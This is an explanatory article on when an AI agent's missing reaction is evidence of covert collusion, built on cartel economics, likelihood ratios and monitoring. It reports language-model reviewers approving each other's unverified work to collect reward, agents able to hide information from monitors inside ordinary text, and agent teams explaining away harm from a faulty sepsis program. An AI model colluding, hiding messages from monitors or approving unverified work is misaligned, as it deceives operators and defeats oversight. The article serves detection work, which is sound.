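# Missing expected reactions as evidence of covert coordination among AI agents

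## When silence is evidence: the basic reasoning

AI agents that compete with each other or check each other's work normally react to what the others do. For example, a selling agent undercuts a rival's high price, and a reviewing agent sends back code that fails its tests. A *missing reaction* is a response that an agent did not make but an independent agent probably would have. Economists, courts and intelligence analysts have long read some missing reactions as signs of secret coordination, and people who study groups of AI agents now have to decide when to do the same. That depends mostly on how often an agent with no secret partner would also have failed to react.

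*PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which two language-model agents (programs in which a large language model chooses actions, uses tools and exchanges messages) work together for ten rounds. In each round, both agents solve a task of their own and then accept or reject the other's work. An agent may accept only after reading the complete log of how its partner did the task. But a log runs to thousands of characters and the agents can exchange only about a thousand, so the complete log never arrives and rejecting is the only verdict the rule allows. At first, one agent does reject. By the fourth round, it has written in its private notes that it shouldn't reject automatically when the log is missing, and it accepts. Its partner also starts accepting, and from then on neither agent objects to anything.

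A record of verdicts in which two reviewers approve each other round after round could come from a secret deal, careful review of good work, or laziness. In this game, the work was correct in 87% of rounds, and reviewers earned points for matching the truth regardless of what they had read. An agent without the log could therefore expect 8.7 points for accepting and 1.3 for rejecting. Luo and colleagues call the result collusion because nobody verified anything and both agents collected the reward, but they add that nothing in the sequence requires an intent to deceive.

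### Terms

*Collusion* means coordination among agents for their own gain, against the rules or against the interests of those they should be competing with or serving. In *Detecting Cartels*, the economist Joseph Harrington (2004) draws the usual distinction between explicit collusion, in which firms communicate directly, and tacit collusion, in which they coordinate through a mutual understanding without direct communication. He acknowledges that the economics literature leaves the boundary unclear. Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003), in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a report for the European Commission, note that tacit collusion may involve no communication at all, and is called collusion only because its outcome can resemble that of an official cartel. Agents in tacit collusion therefore sustain the arrangement by watching and responding to each other's conduct, without ever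 stating an agreement.

Language-model agents can come to behave the same way with or without an explicit agreement. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) tested three models in a version of the mutual-review game. Some pairs began to approve each other after an explicit agreement in their chat, while in other pairs one agent had privately relaxed the rule, and the verdicts alone would not have distinguished the two cases.

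A *monitor* is a person or system that watches the agents' actions, and sometimes their messages, for misconduct. Reading the messages may be enough when agents discuss their plans openly. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (2026), a paper on collusion monitors, uses the term *secret collusion* for agents that cooperate on something their operator has not sanctioned and hide the cooperation from any observer. Such agents can conceal information inside ordinary-looking text, so in principle they can always fool a monitor that reads only the conversation. A monitor therefore has good reason to look at the agents' actions too, including actions that should have occurred but didn't.

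Judging that a reaction "ought to have occurred" requires a standard. For sellers, it is the *competitive benchmark*, the price or conduct to expect when each agent does the best it can for itself alone. Harrington notes that competition in this sense means only the absence of collusion, not the textbook ideal in which price falls to cost. Prices may be high in a market with two sellers even if neither is colluding. For reviewers, the equivalent standard is what a reviewer would do if it had nothing to gain from the other's goodwill.

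### Competition, complaint, retaliation

Missing competition is the most familiar missing reaction. Harrington gives the example of a sales representative who grows suspicious after being told not to bid for certain customers, or not to offer a reasonable discount when the business might go elsewhere. A seller acting for itself would want that business. Software can carry out the same kind of instruction. *Algorithmic pricing and competition in G7 jurisdictions* (2025), a background note from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), describes a British case in which two sellers of posters and frames agreed not to undercut each other on Amazon's UK marketplace and used pricing software to keep to the agreement. A shopper comparing their prices would have noticed, at most, that neither seller ever undercut the other.

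The two reviewers are an example of a missing complaint, where an agent notices a fault, or notices that it lacks evidence it needs, and does not object.

Missing retaliation is harder to interpret. Suppose that an agent buying advertisements for one retailer starts bidding on a rival's brand name, which raises the rival's costs, and that the rival's agent could easily do the same but doesn't respond for months. The two may have traded favours elsewhere. But tacit collusion also depends on the threat of retaliation. Ivaldi and colleagues explain that firms keep prices high because each expects any *deviation* from the arrangement to bring a *punishment* severe enough to make deviating unprofitable. If one member of a supposed cartel cuts its price and the others do nothing, their inaction is a reason to doubt that the cartel exists. Before treating a silence as evidence of collusion, a monitor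 has to work out what colluders would have done at that moment.

### The rule

A silence is evidence of collusion only if it is more probable when the agents collude than when they act independently. The *likelihood ratio* measures this by dividing the probability of the silence if the agents collude by its probability if they do not. A ratio above 1 raises the probability of collusion, a ratio of 1 leaves it unchanged, and a ratio below 1, as with the unpunished price cut, lowers it.

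The best-known example of this reasoning is in Doyle's story *Silver Blaze*. Somebody takes a racehorse from its stable at night, and Sherlock Holmes draws the police inspector's attention to "the curious incident of the dog in the night-time". The inspector objects that the dog did nothing. Holmes infers that the visitor was somebody the dog knew, because it would have barked at a stranger. The inference is good because the dog would seldom have kept quiet for a stranger, but it would have been very weak if the dog had been old and deaf.

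The slogan that absence of evidence isn't evidence of absence is wrong if taken literally, but it is nearly right when the evidence would be very hard to find even if it existed. The philosopher Elliott Sober tested the slogan with the same tool, which he calls the Law of Likelihood. Under this law, an observation favours one hypothesis over another when it is more probable under that hypothesis, and the ratio of the two probabilities measures by how much. Sober's main example is the fossil record. If two living species share an ancestor and evolution is gradual, intermediates between them must once have existed; if the species have separate origins, intermediates may never have existed. Finding an intermediate fossil therefore supports common ancestry, and failing to find one supports separate ancestry. The support from failing to find one can be tiny, since most animals leave no fossil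 that anyone will ever dig up. Suppose the chance of finding an existing intermediate is one in a thousand, and the chance that intermediates existed under separate ancestry is one half. The failure to find one then favours separate ancestry by a ratio of only about 1.0005.

The probability that a monitor assigns to collusion before checking for a reaction is a weighted average of the probabilities it would assign after seeing one and after seeing none. So if seeing a reaction would lower that probability, seeing none must raise it.

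Sober also cautions that when an expected thing fails to appear, something else usually appears in its place, and the evidence is whatever appeared, described as fully as possible. "The reviewer did not object" is too thin a description, because it fits both "the reviewer approved within a second, without opening the file" and "the reviewer approved after running forty tests", which have very different likelihood ratios.

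In *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, Brewer disputes the view that the value of a silence depends only on how strongly one expected the evidence. Brewer argues that this view cannot explain why researchers in sciences of the deep past appeal to absent evidence even when they had no great expectation of finding any. Brewer instead holds that such appeals are justified because they give researchers a scaffold for investigating the auxiliary hypotheses around the main one. That seems right as an account of when a silence is worth following up. A monitor can reasonably open an inquiry because of a weak silence, and find out along the way whether the agent ever saw the fault. The monitor still needs the ratio before making an accusation.

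### A worked example

The calculation uses three numbers. The *expected reaction rate* is the probability that an independent agent in the same position would have reacted. The *colluders' reaction rate* is the same probability for a colluding agent. The *base rate* is the share of agent pairs that collude, setting aside any evidence from the case at hand. The figures below are illustrative.

Say that independent agents react to a provocation 60% of the time and colluders 10% of the time. Independent agents then stay silent on 40% of occasions and colluders on 90%, so one silence has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.4 = 2.25. To update, convert the base rate into odds and multiply:

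odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

A base rate of 1% is odds of 1 to 99. One silence, with a likelihood ratio of 2.25, raises the probability of collusion from 1% to about 2.2%, which is hardly enough to justify an inquiry. If the silences are independent, their ratios multiply. Five silences have a combined ratio of 2.25 to the fifth power, or about 58, which raises the probability to about 37%. Ten raise it to about 97%.

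A reaction has a likelihood ratio of 0.1/0.6, or one sixth, so one objection offsets slightly more than two silences. Ten silences alone give a probability of 97%, and adding one objection lowers it to about 85%.

Now suppose reactions are rare, with independent agents reacting 5% of the time and colluders 1%. Independent agents still react five times as often as colluders, compared with six times in the previous example, but each silence is now much weaker evidence. The ratio for one silence is 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04, so ten silences raise the probability of collusion only from 1% to about 1.5%. Reaching even odds would take more than a hundred. The expected reaction rate limits how strong the evidence can be. Even if colluders never react, the ratio for one silence cannot exceed 1 divided by the independent agent's probability of silence. That limit is 2.5 at an expected reaction rate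 of 60%, 20 at 95%, and 1.05 at 5%. A monitor therefore gets more evidence from silence after one provocation that almost any independent agent would answer than from silence after dozens that most would ignore.

| Silences in a row | Reaction rates 60% and 10% | Reaction rates 5% and 1% | Rates 60% and 10%, with passive agents possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 1 | 2.2% | 1.0% | 2.0% |
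| 5 | 37% | 1.2% | 8.0% |
| 10 | 97% | 1.5% | 9.1% |
| 20 | over 99.9% | 2.3% | 9.1% |

*Probability of collusion, from a base rate of 1%. In each pair of rates the independent agents' rate comes before the colluders'.*

Multiplying the ratios is valid only if each silence is independent evidence, and agents built on the same model may well miss the same faults for the same reason. The 1% base rate is also questionable. In Luo and colleagues' mutual-review game, both sides approved without evidence in 65% of rounds played by the model the researchers started from. A monitor who knew that a workplace had the same incentives would have no good reason to start at 1%.

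### The passive agent

The last column of the table adds a third hypothesis. So far, the agents have been either colluding or independent and alert. They could also be passive, reacting only 10% of the time, as colluders do, because they do not notice or do not bother. In this column, passivity has a prior probability of 10%, collusion stays at 1%, and alert independence has the remaining 89%.

Each further silence now counts only against the hypothesis that the agents are alert and independent. Colluders and passive agents produce silence at the same rate, so the odds between them stay at 1 to 10. The probability of collusion rises toward 1/11, about 9%, but never exceeds it, however long the silence lasts. After ten silences the monitor can be almost certain that these are not alert, independent agents, and about 91% sure that they are merely passive. The earlier figure of 97% was correct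 for the two explanations it compared, but that calculation left out passivity, the most likely explanation.

Harrington makes a similar point about markets. A failed test for competition shows that firms' behaviour is inconsistent with the competitive models the economist specified, but it does not establish that the firms colluded. Holmes's inference from the quiet dog has the same problem. The stable boy on watch that night had been given opium in his supper, and a drugged dog would have been as quiet as one that knew the intruder.

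Passive agents are easy to find. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine on the same jobs. In each team, a project manager divided the work among eight programmers. All the agents were cooperative and none had a conflicting goal. One job was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, the share of sepsis cases the program caught was about 59 percentage points lower when a team wrote it. Teams were less likely to test the assembled program on real data and to discover that it was missing sick patients. When they did discover it, they were less likely to attempt a repair, and some agents passed the responsibility to a colleague or explained the harm away. Across the five models studied, these differences in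 testing, discovering and fixing accounted for 84% of the gap between teams and single agents.

In a second job, a news recommender, the same habits were visible but consistently explained the safety gap for only one model. All five models also came from one company. Still, a monitor who saw eight programmers say nothing about a dangerous program might well suspect a pact where none existed. If passivity is that common in teams, a prior of 10% is too low. Raising it to 30%, with collusion still at 1%, lowers the ceiling to about 3%.

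The ceiling depends on colluders and passive agents being equally quiet. If colluders react 5% of the time and passive agents 10%, silence does favour collusion, but so weakly that the two explanations become equally probable only after more than forty silences. Colluders may also react more often than passive agents, because only colluders have a motive to stage an occasional dispute. The OECD note cites a warning, from a study by the French and German competition authorities, that algorithms could generate occasional price differences to conceal a cartel. If colluders do this, an unbroken silence is evidence of passivity.

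Observing more silence toward the partner is therefore a poor way to determine whether the agent is colluding. The monitor needs an observation that is more likely under one hypothesis than the other. The natural candidate is the agent's response to an outsider's faulty work, because a passive agent rarely objects to anyone's work, whereas a colluder stays silent selectively to protect its partner. Suppose a colluder would object to an outsider's faulty work 60% of the time and a passive agent 10%. If the probability of collusion is 9% after ten silences toward the partner, one objection to an outsider raises it to about 37%, and a second to about 77%.

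Even a test for selectivity can fail with language-model agents. Cahyono took pairs that had settled into approving each other, stopped the reward, and replaced one agent with a fresh copy with no memory of the arrangement. The remaining agent had learned to treat a summary as good enough, and it kept accepting unverified work from the new copy in 73%, 99% or 56% of its verdicts, depending on the model. A test for selectivity would have classed many of these agents as passive, and that may have been right.

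### What has to be true before a silence counts

The calculation depends on the expected reaction rate, which is a product of several probabilities. Any of them can be low for reasons unrelated to collusion.

Silence is evidence only if the agent noticed the provocation. Many of the programmers in the sepsis teams worked on one module and never ran the whole program, so they had nothing to report. Similarly, a seller that sees only its own falling sales may not know that a rival has cut its price. According to the OECD's *Information Sharing in Competition Policy* (2026), firms need information about their rivals to distinguish a deliberate price cut from a dip in demand.

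Reacting must also have been possible and worthwhile for the agent. A seller with no spare stock gains nothing by undercutting. A programmer told to stay inside its module may be right to leave the rest alone, as Srinivasan and colleagues concede, since agents that overstep their assignment also cause harm. The expected reaction rate should come from independent agents that have been through the same feedback. In Cahyono's mutual-review experiment, a reviewer whose objections have been marked wrong several times running may stop objecting regardless of what its partner does. Its silence should therefore not be judged against pairs that never received a reward. Those pairs never approved each other's unverified work, so using them as the baseline would put the expected reaction rate close to 100% and make a single silence look like strong evidence of coordination.

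Silence is weaker evidence when the monitor can miss reactions. An agent may complain in a channel that the monitor does not read, or quietly repair the fault itself. Suppose that the agents in the main example behave as before, but the monitor sees only half of all reactions. The visible reaction rates drop from 60% and 10% to 30% and 5%, and the ratio for one silence falls from 2.25 to about 1.36. Ten silences then yield a probability of about 18% instead of 97%.

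Last, the monitor must consider the innocent causes of silence and give each a prior probability and its own reaction rate, as with the passive agent. The easiest cause to forget is good work, which gives a reviewer nothing to object to. Where possible, the monitor should estimate the rates by observing comparable agents that have had no chance to collude, because a guess about what a reasonable agent would do can be badly wrong. Cahyono also piloted the experiment in two simulated markets but had to abandon them. The fresh agents there had no habit of competing to return to, so Cahyono couldn't tell whether a pair that kept its prices high was still colluding or just continuing as before.

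## What game theory predicts colluders will and will not do

A monitor needs a theory of why colluders cooperate before it can judge what they would have done at a given moment. Every member of a cartel could earn more today by undercutting the others, and no court will enforce their bargain. Economists explain the restraint by repeated interaction. A seller that expects to meet the same rivals again may pass up a gain today because it would lose more later by taking it.

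### One undercut against the profits lost to punishment

Harrington (2018), in *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents*, considers two firms that each choose a high or a low price. If both choose high, each earns 3, and if both choose low, each earns 2. If only one chooses low, it earns 4 and the other earns 1. When the firms meet only once, the low price earns more whatever the other firm does, so both choose it and earn 2.

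Now suppose the firms meet repeatedly, without knowing which meeting will be the last. Each firm can base its price on what has happened so far. Under the *grim trigger* strategy, a firm charges the high price until any firm charges the low one, then charges the low price forever.

Whether this works depends on how much the firms value future profit. The *discount factor*, δ, is what one euro of profit in the next period is worth today, so a patient firm has a δ close to 1. Let C be a firm's profit per period while both collude, D its profit in the period when it undercuts, and N its profit once competition has returned. A firm that keeps colluding earns C in every period, which is worth C/(1 − δ) today. A firm that undercuts earns D once and N ever after, which is worth D + δN/(1 − δ). Colluding is at least as profitable when

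δ ≥ (D − C) / (D − N)

The fraction is the gain from one undercut divided by the sum of that gain and the profit lost in each later period of punishment.

Harrington's figures give a threshold of (4 − 3)/(4 − 2) = 1/2. Two firms that sell identical goods at the same cost face the same threshold. If they collude, each earns half the monopoly profit, M. A firm that charges slightly less than the other takes every customer and earns almost M, but competition then drives profit to zero. The condition is therefore δ ≥ (M − M/2)/(M − 0) = 1/2.

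Ivaldi and colleagues show how the minimum discount factor needed to sustain collusion depends on the market. For n identical firms it is 1 − 1/n, so three firms need at least 2/3, because each has a smaller share to protect and more customers to gain by cheating. Slow reactions also raise the threshold. If a firm can cheat for ten periods before its rival responds, two firms need a discount factor of about 0.93. If an outside innovator has a 20% chance of wiping out both firms in any period, they need 0.625, since a firm that may soon disappear has less future profit to lose. Agents that their operator may replace at any moment could be in a similar position.

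Collusion is even harder to sustain when both firms know which period is the last. Neither can be punished after that period, so both undercut. Because they foresee this, they also have no reason to hold back in the period before, and the same reasoning applies all the way back to the first period. Conditions like these help a monitor set the base rate for collusion. Where they rule out an effective threat of punishment, high prices probably have a cause other than collusion.

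The threat must also be credible. Ivaldi and colleagues require that the deviating firm lose enough to be deterred and that its rivals find it in their own interest to carry out the punishment. Grim trigger easily meets the second requirement because the punishment is ordinary competition, but the loss may be too small. A price war below cost hurts the deviating firm more, but it also hurts the firms that wage it.

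*On the Theory of Infinitely Repeated Games with Discounting* (Abreu, 1988) shows how colluders can make punishments credible even when players lose by carrying them out. Each player is assigned one punishment, which is the same whatever its offence. If the player refuses to go along with the punishment, the others restart it from the beginning. Abreu proved that, in the games the paper studies, these *simple penal codes* can sustain any course of play that credible strategies can sustain.

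A monitor therefore can't expect the punishment to match the offence, since a small discount may bring the same response as a large one. Punishments also have no standard length. In simulations by Hanaki and colleagues that Harrington describes, programs chose among 26 simple pricing rules and came to favour four. One punished a price cut for a single period and another punished it forever. A third stopped when the rival returned to the high price, and the fourth stopped when the rival retaliated. A one-period punishment would be easy to miss in monthly figures.

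Mailath, Nocke and White (2004) show in *When the Punishment Must Fit the Crime* that Abreu's result doesn't always hold in games where players can move one after another. In these games, players can sustain some outcomes only if the punishment depends on what the offender did as well as on who it was. Two reviewers who take turns judging each other's work are in such a game, so a proportionate response from one of them doesn't rule out collusion.

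### Threats that nobody carries out

If the threat of punishment is strong enough, no firm undercuts the others, so there is nothing to punish. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, saw that this is a problem for anyone who studies market data. In the earlier models, they wrote, the incentives are so perfect that the deterrents "are never observed". They give the example of firms that have divided a market by territory. Each firm knows the others would quickly notice and respond to poaching, so none poaches, and an outsider sees only local monopolies.

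An absence of price wars is about as probable under stable collusion as under steady competition, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1. The price level is more informative. A firm that expects no punishment gains from undercutting a high price today and loses nothing later, so if it doesn't undercut, that missing reaction needs explaining.

### Price wars inside a working cartel

In Green and Porter's model, firms choose how much to produce, and they can see the market price but not each other's output. Demand also fluctuates in ways they can't observe, so a low price could mean either that a rival overproduced or that demand fell. The firms therefore settle on a *trigger price*. While the market price stays above it, each firm produces its share of the monopoly output. When the price falls below it, they all produce competitive quantities for a fixed number of periods and then go back to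 colluding.

In Green and Porter's model, no firm ever cheats in equilibrium, and every firm knows that a low price must come from weak demand. They fight a price war anyway, because overproducing would become profitable if they stopped responding to low prices this way. The occasional price war therefore keeps the collusion stable. Before Green and Porter's paper, economists commonly read such episodes as the collapse of a cartel, and some concluded that regulators had little to do in industries where cartels kept collapsing.

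In one illustration of the model, an industry reports prices weekly, and a price below a trigger level starts a ten-week price war. While the firms collude, this has a 2.5% chance of happening each week, so a war breaks out about once a year. These values are close to Porter's estimates for American rail freight in the 1880s. Such a cartel has only a 27% chance of going a year without a war, and a 7% chance of going two. If independent firms never produce such price swings, two years without one have a likelihood ratio of about 0.07 for this type of cartel versus independent firms. That is strong evidence against this type of cartel, but no evidence against one whose members can see each other's prices.

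Ivaldi and colleagues present a simpler version, from the economist Jean Tirole, in which more noise requires longer price wars. Each of two firms sees only its own sales, and in any period demand may vanish altogether. A firm that sells nothing can't tell whether it was unlucky or undercut, so both firms then price at cost for a while. With a discount factor of 0.9, their formula implies that wars must last at least two periods if demand vanishes 10% of the time, and at least eight if it vanishes 40% of the time. Above about 44%, no war is long enough to deter cheating. Colluding agents that can't observe each other's actions well should therefore have visible fights, while those that can may have none.

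### Two readings of an unanswered harm

How strongly an unpunished price cut counts as evidence against collusion depends on how often colluders and independent rivals would each respond to a cut. Suppose, for illustration, that colluders would respond to an open cut 95% of the time and independent rivals 60% of the time. No response is then one eighth as likely under collusion as under independence (0.05/0.40). A monitor who had put the probability of collusion at 20% should lower it to about 3%.

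If the other firms do respond to a price cut, the monitor learns less, because independent firms also match price cuts to keep their customers. *Algorithmic collusion* (Dorner, 2021) proposes distinguishing punishment from ordinary competition by whether the response sacrifices short-run profit. Any competitor would choose the price that earns it the most in the short run, whereas sacrificing profit makes sense only as part of a longer plan. The paper therefore accepts only responses that sacrifice profit as strong evidence of an attempt at tacit collusion. But punishment that costs a firm little may sometimes be enough to keep prices up, so where costly punishment is absent, the paper suggests looking for firms that don't lower their prices despite an obvious short-term gain.

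Other harms can go unanswered because the injured agent has agreed to them. Suppose two sellers take turns winning contracts. Each makes no serious attempt to compete when it is the other's turn, because it will win the next contract. That would be strange conduct for an independent seller. If each contract is worth M, the discount factor is δ, and taking a contract out of turn ends the arrangement for good, then waiting is worth δM/(1 − δ²) and taking the contract now is worth M. Waiting is better if δ is at least about 0.62. This threshold is higher than the 1/2 needed to split every period's sales, because the waiting seller earns nothing today. Turn-taking suits contracts that two sellers can't divide. With Harrington's payoffs, the sellers would do better to price high together, since that earns them 6 jointly in each period, against 5 when one undercuts the other.

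Side payments can also keep an injured agent from reacting. Ivaldi and colleagues note that firms may compensate each other in kind instead of with money, or make concessions in another market where both are active. They also consider such schemes implausible without an explicit agreement. If an agent appears to have been compensated for not reacting to a harm, the monitor should therefore search for messages and for whatever the agent received in return.

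An agent's failure to react to a rival's harmful move can lower the probability of collusion if the move broke the suspected arrangement, or raise it if the move was part of the arrangement. A monitor might therefore explain away an unpunished price cut by deciding afterwards that it was the rival's turn to cut prices. To guard against this, the monitor should write down the suspected schedule before looking at the next round.

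### Forbearance across several markets

Firms that compete in several markets have more concessions to trade and more places to retaliate. Each may compete less aggressively in one market to avoid retaliation in the others, which economists call *mutual forbearance*. *Multimarket Contact and Collusive Behavior* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1990) analyzes the conditions under which such contact makes collusion easier.

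An example from Ivaldi and colleagues shows how collusion in one market can support collusion in another. Firms A and B are alone in one market and share a second with firm C. Let the monopoly profit be 100 per period in each market and the discount factor 0.6. Three firms need a discount factor of at least 2/3 to collude, so the second market on its own should be competitive. But A and B can leave C 40% of it, which is just enough to stop C from undercutting, and take 30% each. Continued collusion is worth 125 to A in the first market and 75 in the second, while undercutting would bring in 100 in either. A would therefore cheat in the second market if it risked losing only the collusion there. If cheating anywhere ends the collusion everywhere, A's best deviation is to cheat in both markets at once, which brings in 200. Colluding in both is also worth 200, so the arrangement just holds.

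A monitor who watched only the second market would see A and B pass up a profitable undercut for no apparent reason. If one of them cheated there, part of the punishment would come in the first market, which the monitor wasn't watching. Agents that meet on many tasks or platforms pose the same problem.

Colluding firms may even stay out of each other's markets or territories. *Collusion at the Extensive Margin* (Byford and Gans, 2014) extends Bernheim and Whinston's model to this case, where the missing reaction is a rival's entry. There is also evidence that American airlines hold back from competing on fares. *Does Multimarket Contact Facilitate Tacit Collusion?* reports that carriers that share few routes do not cooperate on fares, while those that share many coordinate almost perfectly. These estimates depend on a model of how airlines compete, and they don't show whether the carriers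 ever communicated.

### High prices with no threats behind them

The agents discussed so far held back because they expected to lose something later. Learning algorithms can arrive at high prices without any such expectation. In *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, Banchio and Mantegazza (2022) studied a simple form of Q-learning, in which a program keeps a running estimate of what each action is worth, usually takes the action with the highest estimate, and occasionally picks one at random. Their programs had no memory of past play, so they could not follow a strategy of retaliation.

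In one experiment, two programs each had two dollars and chose whether to pay them into a shared pool. The pool grew by a factor g, between 1 and 2, and the programs split it equally. Keeping the money pays better whatever the other program does. Yet when g was high, the programs cooperated most of the time, in irregular cycles.

Banchio and Mantegazza call the cause *spontaneous coupling*. While both programs cooperate, their occasional experiments make defecting look profitable, and eventually one of them switches. The other soon learns that defecting is better for it too. Payoffs drop when both defect, and each program quickly lowers its estimate of the payoff from defecting because it keeps taking that action. It seldom tries cooperating, so its estimate for cooperating stays near the value it had when both programs cooperated. Cooperating then looks better again, and both return to it.

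Banchio and Mantegazza proved that, for programs that start with identical estimates, this can happen only if the share of periods in which a program picks at random is below 1 − √((2 − g)/g). That limit is about 18% when g is 1.2 and 67% when g is 1.8. The effect disappears in algorithms that update all their estimates at the same speed. In a model of online advertising auctions, the same mechanism led bidders to divide the keywords between them. Two advertising agents may therefore avoid bidding on each other's brand names without having exchanged anything.

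To an outside observer, the spells of joint defection look much like the price wars in Green and Porter's model. A brief price cut could help distinguish the two. One low payoff barely changes a slow learner's estimates, so a prompt and severe response suggests that the agents are enforcing some arrangement.

These programs are making a mistake, since either could earn more in any period by defecting. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) shows that prices can also be high when sellers don't make this mistake. In its model, buyers go to whichever of two sellers is cheaper. One seller uses a learning algorithm with a *no-regret* guarantee, which means that over many rounds it earns nearly as much as the best single price would have earned in hindsight. The other then looks for the prices that earn it the most against that algorithm. This second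 seller can draw its prices from a fixed distribution, which can't contain a threat because it never responds to anything, and both sellers still earn a substantial fraction of the monopoly revenue.

A short calculation shows how this is possible. Let the monopoly price be 1. The second seller varies its price between 0.37 and 1 so that the chance that its price exceeds p is 0.37/p. The learner then earns 0.37 on average at any price in that range, because a higher price loses exactly as much in sales as it gains in margin. A slight change to the distribution makes the learner prefer a price just below 1. The second seller undercuts that price in about 63% of rounds and also earns 0.37. Together they collect 0.74 of the monopoly revenue. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues support this fraction with numerical evidence, but the fractions they could prove are small.

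The learner in this example loses the customer in nearly two rounds out of three and hardly ever cuts its price. A monitor could easily mistake this for collusion, but the learner is not colluding with anyone and would gain nothing by cutting its price. If the learner's algorithm also meets a stricter condition, called no swap regret, the second seller can draw its prices from a fixed distribution that leaves neither seller with an incentive to change strategy. When both sellers' algorithms have no swap regret, prices fall to the competitive level.

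### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | Usual prices | After a rival's open price cut | After another harm from a rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent competition | At the competitive benchmark | Rivals match it where that pays | An answer where that pays |
| Collusion, conduct easy to see | High and steady | A prompt answer, often a costly one | The same, if the harm breaks the arrangement |
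| Collusion, conduct hard to see | High, with occasional price wars | A war, if prices or sales fall far enough | Often none, because the cause is unclear |
| Turn-taking or side payments | High and steady | An answer, if the cut came out of turn | No answer, but a favour in return |
| Mutual forbearance | High where the firms meet | An answer, perhaps in another market | An answer, perhaps in another market |
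| Learning without threats | High, sometimes in cycles | No prompt punishment | No prompt punishment |
| Passivity | High or low | No answer | No answer, whoever caused it |

*Typical predictions. "Open" means that the rivals can see the cut.*

If an agent openly cuts its price in breach of the supposed arrangement and no one responds anywhere, the last two rows fit best, and neither involves a secret partner. Other unanswered harms also fit turn-taking and side payments, and in those cases the favour given in return distinguishes collusion from passivity.

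### Whether collusion requires punishment

Harrington argues that collusion consists of strategies that reward a firm for keeping to a high price and punish it for departing from that price, and that high prices are only the result. Calvano and colleagues reported in 2020 that pricing algorithms can learn such strategies. They adopted the same definition because it excludes high prices that come from a failure to optimise.

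Spontaneous coupling fits that scheme as a failure to optimise, although buyers still pay the high prices. The result of Arunachaleswaran and colleagues is harder to place, because both sellers pursue their own revenue competently and neither makes a threat. They suggest that the definition of algorithmic collusion may have to expand. The economist Joseph Farrell draws a related distinction in Bates White's *The Oligopoly Problem, Trigger Strategies, and "Coordinated Effects"*. Deliberate trigger strategies require careful coordination, but responses that are not meant as trigger strategies may not, and Farrell warns that calling such responses "coordination" can confuse the analysis.

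If every high price counted as collusion, the term would cover the learner in the example above, which only tried to earn as much as it could. But a monitor who looks only for threats will miss high prices that cost buyers money, so the price level needs a separate check.

Algorithms make threats easier to find. Harrington points out that a manager's strategy exists only in the manager's head, whereas an algorithm's strategy is in its code. An investigator can in principle read the code, or feed it invented prices and record what it charges in response. This could expose a grim trigger even in a market where nobody has ever cut a price. The same test would find no threat from the second seller in Arunachaleswaran and colleagues' paper, because that seller draws its prices from a fixed distribution regardless of what the other seller does.

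## Bids and prices that should have been there: market data

Investigators of ordinary cartels rarely have code to read, but they often have records of what firms bid or charged. Some of these records are complete enough to show which bids and prices nobody offered.

Public construction contracts provide some of the best records. In a *first-price sealed-bid auction*, each firm submits one secret price, the lowest price wins, and the buyer pays the winner that price. Many buyers also set a *reserve price*, the most they will pay. Firms that rig such an auction agree on who will win. The others either stay away or submit *cover bids*, which they intend to lose.

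### A gap just above the winning bid

Chassang, Kawai and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Screens for Noncompetitive Bidding in Procurement Auctions*, studied two sets of Japanese public works auctions in which all bids become public afterwards. The smaller set has 7,111 auctions held by 14 municipalities between 2004 and 2018, with an average reserve price of about $230,000 and an average of about seven bidders. The larger has 78,272 auctions held by the Ministry of Land, Infrastructure and Transportation between 2001 and 2006, with an average reserve price of about $1 million and an average of about ten bidders.

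From each bid, Chassang and colleagues subtracted the lowest rival bid, then divided the difference by the reserve price. The result is the margin by which the firm won (negative) or lost (positive). With so many firms pricing the same job, one would expect many margins near zero. In both sets, however, the histogram of margins dips at zero, because winning bids tend to have few losing bids just above them.

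Most of the losing bids were close to the winning bid, though. In the city auctions, the gap was within 2% of the reserve price for half of them. A firm that had cut its bids by 2% would have won more than four times as often in either set of auctions. We therefore have to explain both why winners didn't ask for slightly more and why losers didn't ask for slightly less.

### Why a competitive bidder would not leave the gap

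A firm's expected profit from a bid is the bid minus the firm's cost, multiplied by its chance of winning. A firm with a cost of 90 that bids 100 and has a 30% chance of winning has an expected profit of 10 × 0.30 = 3.0. If no rival ever bids between 100 and 101, a bid of 101 would win just as often and raise the expected profit to 11 × 0.30 = 3.3, so a firm acting for itself would raise its bid.

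Bidding 100 is better than bidding 101 only if the firm's chance of winning at 101 is at most 3.0/11, or about 27.3%. This means that if the firm raised its bid to 101, it would lose at least one in eleven of the contracts it would have won at 100. That can happen only if rivals regularly bid just above 100.

An outsider doesn't know the firm's cost, but the argument works without it. Let b be the firm's bid, b′ a higher bid, c its cost, and D(b) its chance of winning with a bid of b. If b is at least as profitable as b′, then

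(b − c) D(b) ≥ (b′ − c) D(b′)

which rearranges to

b D(b) − b′ D(b′) ≥ c [D(b) − D(b′)]

The right-hand side can't be negative, because costs are at least zero and a higher bid never wins more often. So b′D(b′) can't exceed bD(b), whatever the cost. In the example, raising the bid to 101 must reduce the chance of winning from 30% to 29.7% or less. For a firm known to have a cost of 90, the limit is much stricter, at 27.3%. A firm whose rivals never bid just above it fails even the weaker requirement. In economists' terms, the elasticity of demand must be −1 or lower, and it is close to zero where the gap is empty.

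Firms base their bids on what they believe, but the data record only outcomes. Chassang and colleagues prove that beliefs and outcomes converge over many auctions if firms' beliefs are right on average and firms can see past results. The proof also requires the analyst to select auctions using only information the firm had when it bid. The analyst can select by town or by the size of the firm's own bid, but not by whether the firm won, because looking only at wins makes the firm appear to have been certain of winning when it wasn't. A monitor who collects only cases where an AI agent's silence turned out to do harm makes the same mistake.

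### How much of the bidding could have been competitive

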